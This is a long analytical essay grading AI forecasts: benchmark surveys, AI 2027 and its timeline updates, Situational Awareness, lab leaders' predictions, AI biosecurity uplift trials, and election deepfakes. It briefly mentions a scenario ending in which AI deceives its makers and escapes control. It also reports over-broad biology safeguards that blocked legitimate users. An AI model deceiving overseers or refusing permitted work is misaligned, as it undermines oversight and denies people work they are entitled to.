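Two of the starting values became outdated almost immediately. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to about 72%, and AI Digest updated the reference figures several weeks after the survey opened. Respondents who saw the new figures had an easier task than the table implies. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when it believed the result was 66.3%, but it later corrected the result to 72.6%. With that correction, the OSWorld forecast was the second-largest underestimate among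 the benchmarks, after the Cybench forecast.

Some respondents had expected labs to avoid reporting a high Cybench score because it would bring unwelcome scrutiny. Others thought the test was hard. On revenue, many assumed that sales would double or triple in a year, as they had before. Epoch AI later estimated that the three companies had actually started from about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the more recent growth of frontier companies' revenue even higher, at an annualized factor of eight for the part of 2026 then complete.

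Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the slight advantage of those with longer timelines was small enough to be chance. One year of benchmark scores is weak evidence for either view, because a person can expect scores to rise quickly and still think they reveal little about whether AI can replace workers. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued partly for this reason that human-level AI is decades away.

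Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecast was 60% for the cybersecurity level, 65% for autonomy (a model's ability to act without human direction), and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is about what answering 50% to every question would have scored. Respondents had doubted that models could meaningfully help people with only basic training, which the laboratory trials in the next section test directly.

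### How the authors of *AI 2027* grade their scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of rapid progress, is a dated scenario of how AI systems might automate coding in early 2027, then automate AI research itself, and reach superintelligence within the year. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI before he founded the AI Futures Project. When the scenario was published in April 2025, he and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not, were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, a co-author, called it roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, meaning that events would probably move more slowly than it described.

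In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. It compared how quickly each measure changed in reality and in the scenario. For example, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025 in the scenario, but OpenAI didn't reach that figure until October, which put valuation well behind pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead, reaching about $20 billion by the end of the year compared with $18 billion in the scenario. At 65% of the predicted pace, a year of the scenario's progress takes about 18 months.

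The headline figure depends on how the graders average. Taking the mean or median by category gives 58% to 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred the lower, less flattering range because seven of its 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which it considers less informative than what AI can do.

An earlier independent review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more favorable, judging in autumn 2025 that reality was about a month behind the scenario. It noted that the mid-2025 predictions were the easiest to verify. They covered developments such as unreliable AI assistants and useful coding agents, which already existed in some form when the scenario came out.

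A sharper objection, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, is that the 65% average obscures the low grade for the most important quantity. Research uplift, the speed-up that researchers get from using AI, scored only 17%. The later part of *AI 2027* depends on AI accelerating its own development, so a forecast could be right about revenue and data centers but wrong about everything that follows. Kokotajlo replied that his team had changed its estimate of uplift at the start of 2025. Uplift was lower than they had thought, but it was rising about as fast as they had predicted. This explains the 17%, but it also means the forecasters did not know how much AI was helping researchers when they wrote the scenario. Eli Lifland, another co-author, added that nobody can observe uplift directly, so both the forecast and the grade are educated guesses.

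By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that reality was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, up from the earlier grade. The two grades are not strictly comparable because the graders had dropped some expired predictions, including the late-2025 forecasts of computing power and the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, one of which was a clear miss on SWE-bench Verified (85% predicted, 74.5% achieved). The largest remaining error was in the forecast of how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The team also found little sign that China had consolidated its AI projects under the state, as it does in the story by mid-2026.

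A pace figure covers only what the graders can measure so far, not whether advanced AI will deceive its makers or escape their control. The catastrophe in one of the scenario's two endings results from such behavior, so even a pace of 100% through 2027 would not confirm that ending.

### Timelines that moved later and then earlier

The forecasters have revised their dates several times. According to Wiblin (2026), short timelines spread through the field in early 2025, after OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, and opinion shifted toward longer timelines in the second half of the year. The AI Futures Project also lengthened its timelines, and later corrected several news reports that had misreported the change. It began shortening its timelines again in early 2026.

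Its main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland's median forecast for a slightly more demanding milestone was 2030 when *AI 2027* came out. The table gives later medians from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the August revision.

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
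|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The medians alone don't show how unsure both men were. In August, Lifland put a 10% chance on June 2027 or earlier and another 10% on a date after October 2070.

The August forecasts relied partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI sped up their coding. Their estimates rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticized Anthropic's use of a similar staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and because people struggle to judge their own speed-up. METR's own study of software developers had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought these figures were too low because people who found AI most useful were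 less likely to take part.

Better evidence came in November, after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI assistance caused around 80% of the current acceleration. The speedup estimate is loose, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and falling to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

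Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If the speed-up is real, these forecasters, whom critics accuse of expecting everything too soon, expected it too late. A 4% forecast would then get a Brier score of 0.92, nearly as bad as the superforecasters' score on the olympiad.

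That update unanimously forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. It defines this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, reached a similar view. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its Anthropic study. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several other forecasts that had shortened after the METR report, along with the objections of many sceptics.

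These revisions show that the forecasters respond to evidence in both directions, which people who were only trying to alarm the public would have little reason to do. But a forecast that changes by several years within a few months was never precise. Many of the forecasters also changed their estimates because of the same partly redacted report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

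### "Situational Awareness" after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted that an enormous build-up of computing power would follow and that the US government would eventually take charge of the technology. A mid-2026 scorecard of eight of his main predictions rates three as on track, one as wrong, two as open, and two, about superintelligence, as too early to judge.

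Aschenbrenner did best on investment, which grew even faster than he expected. He was also on track in predicting that models would outperform college graduates at much knowledge work by 2025 or 2026. He expected the computing power used in training and the efficiency with which models use it to each grow by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) a year, so that the two combined, which he called "effective compute", would grow tenfold a year. An audit found this roughly right, though individual models fell up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend, or about six months of progress at his predicted rate.

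Aschenbrenner's clear error was about openly available models. He thought they would fade as American labs kept their best methods secret, but by mid-2026 Chinese models that anyone could download were only about three to six months behind. One reader disputed the grade, arguing that investors still pay heavily for the labs' lead, but the scorecard's compiler kept it because models a few months behind have not faded. The mistake matters because much of the essay's case for secrecy, and for a government project to protect it, assumes that other countries could not soon obtain similar models.

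Aschenbrenner's open predictions are that AI will do the work of an AI researcher by the end of 2027 and that Washington will start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028. As of mid-2026, the compiler had seen no demonstration of AI conducting research from start to finish. METR's November findings make the first prediction more likely, but Anthropic still employed human researchers, and doubling a team's speed is different from replacing it.

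### Predictions by the heads of labs

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most quoted dated prediction by the head of a lab. At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, he said he expected that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months AI may be writing "essentially all of the code". The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026. The first prediction was wrong about the world's software as a whole, since human programmers were still writing much of it in September 2025. Amodei hedged the second with "may", but most readers would have taken it as a forecast for the industry too, and as such it was too early.

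He was more accurate about his own industry. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs. But the date he gave for the whole software industry was right for, at best, a few companies that adopt new models first. He exaggerated how soon the change would come, though he was right about its direction.

A large share of code also sounds more dramatic than its effect on research. Kwa, a METR researcher, has argued that the growth in Anthropic's output of code overstates how much faster its researchers work. Suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so the whole job is faster by a factor of

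1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8

Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed, unless AI also helped with the rest.

Anthropic made a bolder prediction in its March 2025 advice to the White House: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". By "powerful AI" it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work independently for long periods. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to control dangerous AI, gave this about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He credited the company for making a prediction but wanted it to be more precise and to include earlier milestones. His scepticism shows that people who work on AI risk can still think a lab's timeline is far too short. The forecast has a few months left. Greenblatt's estimate predates the evidence of acceleration, and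 the main dispute may turn out to be about how broadly to interpret "most disciplines".

Sam Altman of OpenAI tends to hedge more. In January 2025 he wrote that during the year "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. Coding agents grew quickly in 2025, with Anthropic's Claude Code passing $500 million in annualized revenue by September, while general-purpose assistants struggled to find regular users. But because Altman wrote "may", his prediction would not have been wrong even if agents had done neither. In October 2025 he announced internal goals of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028", and warned that OpenAI might miss them. These are goals rather than forecasts, and OpenAI gave no public test for what counts as an intern. The second goal now looks less ambitious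 than it did, because the AI Futures Project's newest forecasts put a similar milestone earlier.

Longer-range predictions cannot be scored yet. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by 2030. Elon Musk of xAI has predicted it by the end of 2026. Each of the four men defines AGI slightly differently, so one could say it had arrived when the others would not.

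### Errors about capability, society and harm

Forecast accuracy differs sharply by subject. The clearest underestimates are of AI capabilities and come mainly from people outside the labs. Forecasts about society erred in both directions. AI Digest's respondents greatly underestimated how much customers would pay and overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem. *AI 2027* made the same mistake about public opinion. Its authors have suggested that they chose a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year ago even though responses to that survey question haven't changed.

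Governments are particularly hard to predict. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the following year, has graded its predictions since 2018. Through the 2024 edition, they scored 75% on industry, 63% on research and 38% on geopolitics, counting a partial success as half. The geopolitics figure is rough because it covers only four predictions, but Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project also failed to foresee how China's AI industry would develop.

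Hardly any of the scored questions are about actual harm. OpenAI raises a model's biological risk level because of what the model could help someone do, whether or not anyone has been hurt. A forecaster could therefore predict the level correctly but misjudge the number of attacks. Kokotajlo foresaw much of the technology in "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario he wrote in 2021, before he joined OpenAI. Alexander later described it as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. But Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that AI propaganda, one of the dangers in the scenario, has been less effective than he feared.

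### Who writes the questions and who marks the answers

The State of AI Report grades its own forecasts, which leaves room for generosity. Of ten predictions for the year after its 2025 edition, it counted two as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. Its success rate was 20% if only full hits count and 45% if partial hits earn half a point. Across its full record of 69 predictions, the rates are 48% and 57%. The report gives a reason for every verdict and never edits the original wording, so readers can regrade the list. It advises treating the partial hits with suspicion.

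Many of the report's misses were right about direction but wrong about timing. In 2018, it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but that took until about 2022. The authors rightly count the prediction as a miss. Defenders of such warnings can still cite it as one that eventually came true, but critics who say it came true too late to count are using the deadline that the forecaster chose.

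Outside graders have biases too. The person who compiled the scorecard for "Situational Awareness" runs a website devoted to that work and used Claude, Anthropic's model, for much of the research and drafting. The AI Futures Project helped to analyse the AI Digest survey, about half of which covered benchmarks related to AI research, the area the project considers decisive. Sceptics might have asked how many companies had replaced an entire department, or how often AI agents finished a week's work without help.

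The choice of questions can distort a score even when nobody cheats. Concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so scorecards contain many benchmark scores and spending totals and few claims about deception or loss of control. Once nearly every model passes a benchmark, it can no longer separate forecasts of fast progress from forecasts of slow progress, and the AI Futures Project could not register predictions in April 2025 for tests that did not yet exist. A forecaster who predicts each year that no rare event will happen will usually be right, and will earn a good Brier score until one does.

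## Laboratory trials of the 2023 bioweapons warning

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could soon help people carry out biological attacks. Researchers have since run experiments that test parts of this warning. According to Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, Amodei said that Anthropic had spent six months studying the question with biosecurity experts. Making a biological weapon takes some knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and he said the AI tools of 2023 could supply parts of it, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

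Amodei warned that AI might reach an ability. He did not predict an attack or give a probability that could be scored. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had read the written testimony, said in his opening remarks that several witnesses had "put the timeline at two years" for some of the most severe biological dangers, and that it might be shorter. Blumenthal left out the later end of Amodei's range and gave a timeline for the dangers themselves, whereas Amodei had described a risk of new abilities.

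Headline writers did something similar with a later Anthropic report. In September 2026 the company described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that, as Gounder (2026) put it in *Anthropic report*, "could have supported" the development of biological weapons. Engadget's headline was *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026), and HotHardware's was *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). The summary accompanying Leong's article used only the milder phrase "potentially dangerous biological research".

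Amodei's 2023 warning covered the period from July 2025 to July 2026. It should be judged separately on knowledge, practical skill and actual attacks, because AI might give novices the knowledge to make a bioweapon while they still fail in the laboratory, and people who could succeed might never try.

### Knowledge

Early studies found little uplift, the improvement in a person's performance that comes from using AI. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which 100 participants answered questions about creating biological threats. Access to GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The research organization RAND also found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI. Both results fit Amodei's description of 2023 AI tools as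 incomplete and unreliable.

The models then improved faster than most specialists expected. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Most thought it would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, 21 months after Amodei's testimony.

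Even if a model scores highly, a novice may not be able to get the same answers out of it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could, using eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did a single coding task each, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

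With AI, novices were 4.16 times as accurate by the study's measure, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the odds ratio is roughly

(0.17 / 0.83) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 3.9

and the rounding of the two percentages accounts for the gap between 3.9 and 4.16. In everyday terms, novices with AI gave about three and a half times as many correct answers, but they still got more than four-fifths of the problems wrong.

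Novices using AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This comparison favors the novices somewhat, because the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI gave no advantage on one set of tasks, where everyone had received the scientific paper explaining the key method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that handing out the paper removed the need to search for it, a task AI does well. On many tests, AI models alone outscored the novices using them, so some of the wrong answers came from how people used AI rather than from the limits of the models.

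Amodei's extrapolation about knowledge was broadly right, and events were closer to his timetable than to most surveyed experts'. But "all the missing pieces" overstated what novices could get from AI in mid-2025.

### Practical skill

The best test of practical skill took place almost exactly two years after the testimony. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The AI group had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

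The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. The participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core workflow had three tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

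Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start the work and get further through it, but it is not clear that it helped them finish.

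With only nine completions, the main result is weak evidence about whether AI helps. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the rate in the group without AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 completions. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. The trial therefore can't show that AI made no difference. But 73 of the 77 people who had AI failed, so it didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers.

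The researchers also pooled all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. They estimated the probability of some benefit at about 85%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

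The trial may have understated how much AI can help a determined person. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model. But Active Site also made success easier than it would be outside the trial by providing a fully equipped laboratory, simplifying some tasks and never asking anyone to combine them into a single project. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

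Many readers took the result to mean that biology depends on hands-on skill that text cannot teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) identified a further cause: participants chose the wrong materials or methods. Researchers from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio read the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. Many of the 56 had requested several candidates and then used the wrong ones, and others chose the wrong method. Only 29 had a workable approach in their last attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

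Nobody knows whether the others would have succeeded with better advice, and they may have been less able to begin with. Still, the AI models had often given them wrong answers to a problem that required no laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the Active Site result is a poor guide to the end of Amodei's window. The evidence doesn't support the idea that, at the start of the window, AI was enabling many more people to do the work.

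### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would complete the core workflow (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts were too high for both groups of participants.

| Forecasters | Internet alone | With AI |
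|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do in general, perhaps having forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. But their medians imply that AI would make success only 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling.

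Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had erred in the opposite direction, expecting AI to score much lower on exams than it did. Specialists also underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, then overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Someone who judged the danger from exam scores alone would have overestimated the practical threat in 2025.

The same forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% to a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The definition includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. If a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would rise to 0.7%.

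In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, but said it would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. AI then matched them, but the group in the later survey still put the risk at 0.3%. The two surveys used different people and slightly different questions, so the comparison is rough. One explanation is that the first group took a high test score as a sign of broader practical abilities, which the second group didn't think AI had yet.

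The earlier experts also thought that precautions would remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

### Newer models and the labs' safeguards

Evidence about 2026 models comes mainly from written exercises. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a trial in which participants wrote virology protocols. Those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. This is a clear improvement, but a protocol with four critical errors would probably fail.

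The AI company Reflection compared a version of its new Beam model with a rival, Kimi K3, by asking novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the trial was small, that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that professional scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it with laboratory work.

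Trials lag behind the models partly because they are slow. A co-author of the Active Site study, writing for METR (2026), said that it cost $1.9 million and that a team of four had worked on it for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The co-author recommends a large trial every six months and says that labs should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good safeguards take months to develop.

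Anthropic has followed roughly that course. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help with weapons, and it released the model under stricter protections, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). OpenAI also raised its biological risk level in 2025. On 24 July 2026, the day before the three-year deadline, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 put the model in the company's CB-1 category. The September *System Card* (2026) defines CB-1 as the ability to "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". Anthropic judged that its models still fell short of CB-2, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

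CB-1 is close to what Amodei had warned about, and if Anthropic's classification is right, his forecast came true on time. But the company is assessing its own warning, and it can treat a model as dangerous as a precaution while still uncertain whether it is. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's biological risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, urged the company to run more trials with people and to commission independent assessments. Neither Anthropic's classification nor the written exercises can replace a laboratory trial of the 2026 models.

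The safeguards are better evidence that Anthropic believes the warning. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked most biology questions, which shut out many legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut these blocks by about 85% in August because too many harmless requests were triggering them. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was still unusable for professional biology research or drug development because it continued to pass requests in fields such as virology to a less capable model. A company that only wanted to make its product sound powerful would have had little reason to turn those customers away. The size of the cut suggests that the original blocks were much broader than necessary.

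In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used mid-2025 models, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. Anthropic has since added stronger filters. In November 2026, it still limited the least restricted version of its newest model to organizations it had vetted (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Actual attacks

Amodei's window closed without any publicly known large-scale biological attack. He had not predicted that one was likely by then, so its absence does not refute his warning. Three years without a known attack are also weak evidence about the size of the risk. Even if the risk were 1.5% a year, the higher of the experts' estimates, the chance of three years without a large human-caused epidemic would be about 96%.

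The five cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 come closest to observed misuse. The users were scientists, some with links to governments, rather than amateurs learning biology from a chatbot. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*, users with hidden accounts connected through American servers to get around regional blocks and tried to engineer deadlier viruses. These cases are evidence that people with relevant training seek help from AI on dangerous work, but not that anyone built a weapon or that AI had given many more people the ability to build one.

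Trained users may also gain more from AI than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that people with some university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. The Active Site trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it provides little evidence about trained users. The co-author writing for METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but expects them to be much harder to run because experts are hard to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and the work could be dangerous.

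## Observed outcomes for elections, hacking and jobs

Other AI warnings are about events that leave public records, such as election results, company disclosures of hacks and governments' monthly employment figures. Lab staff gave some of the best-known of these warnings, but many came from governments, banks and academics.

### The 2024 election warnings

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked manipulated and falsified information as the most severe short-term global risk, and said it would present "one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process" over the next two years, when almost three billion people were due to vote. In a second article, the World Economic Forum (2024) attributed the growing concern largely to AI, which bad actors could use to flood the world with false narratives. According to IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the ranking came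 from a survey of 1,490 experts in academia, business, government and civil society. It was not a lab warning, but lab leaders shared the concern. Sam Altman had told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that AI's ability to manipulate and persuade voters was "a significant area of concern".

The forum's two years ended in January 2026. The best-known review of what happened in 2024 is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, in which the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analysed every case in WIRED magazine's worldwide database. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a cloned voice to talk with voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the other 39 deceptions would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to produce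 without AI, using actors or photo editors.

The most famous case was a robocall in January 2024 in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Carr and Köhler, writing for the Munich Security Conference, say up to 25,000 people received it. The call used a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it. Among the false claims about the US election that the News Literacy Project tracked, "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were seven times as common as AI-generated items.

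Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reached a similar conclusion. They found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the 2024 European elections (VICE, 2024), 16 of them from the British general election (IET, 2024). The institute found far more in the US campaign but described the volume as "still relatively moderate", as quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2024). In a written submission to the British Parliament, the institute said it had no conclusive evidence that AI falsehoods had meaningfully affected any 2024 result. It explained that AI produced much less misleading content than politicians and influencers did, and that the people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with them.

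These counts are incomplete. A similar list kept by the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries, and no public database captures everything that people send each other privately. Kapoor and Narayanan were also assessing their own forecast, since they had predicted before 2024 that AI would not cause a misinformation crisis. One objection to the cost comparison is that AI might matter by making thousands of fakes affordable, even if each one was already cheap. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that spreading a false story is harder than making one, and that AI doesn't make spreading it much easier. The small number of viral items fits that answer.

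The forum's ranking covered all misinformation, including politicians' lies that involve no AI, so the record of AI deepfakes cannot refute it. But the claim that AI would make the problem so much worse was already exaggerated given the evidence available in January 2024. People had voiced nearly the same fear before the 2020 US election, and it had not come true.

The strongest objection to this reassuring record concerns trust. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris was AI-generated. Kapoor and Narayanan count the liar's dividend among AI's real dangers. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the tactic on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called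 a scandal misinformation regained some support when people read about it, but not when they watched it on video. Better deepfakes could make video evidence easier to dismiss. Researchers at the Turing Institute also worried that hype around AI threats was eroding trust, according to UKTN (2024). If so, the people who warned about elections contributed to some of the harm.

### GPT-2's staged release

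In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text and spam. Amodei, then at OpenAI, helped develop the model. The company released a small version first, then larger ones, and released the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI had called the delay an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong decision, so the warning was less confident than its reputation suggests, but it still overestimated the danger. OpenAI's caution cannot explain why no wave of misinformation followed, because two graduate students published their own copy of the full model in August 2019, and Meta's far more powerful LLaMA became widely available in 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan found no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion with LLaMA or any other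 language model.

### Persuasion experiments and the 2026 midterms

Experiments published after the 2024 elections suggest that AI can be more persuasive than that record implies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot. A chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the estimated effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, the shift was about ten points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. The most persuasive models used many factual claims, and a larger share of their claims were false than those of less persuasive models.

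But participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot. In the 2026 midterm campaign, only 8% of American adults said they had used one for election information, according to survey data that Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite from the Pew Research Center. Suppose that 8% of voters talked to a chatbot built to favor one candidate, and that it switched the votes of two in every hundred of them. The change in the winner's margin would be

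2 × 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.32 percentage points

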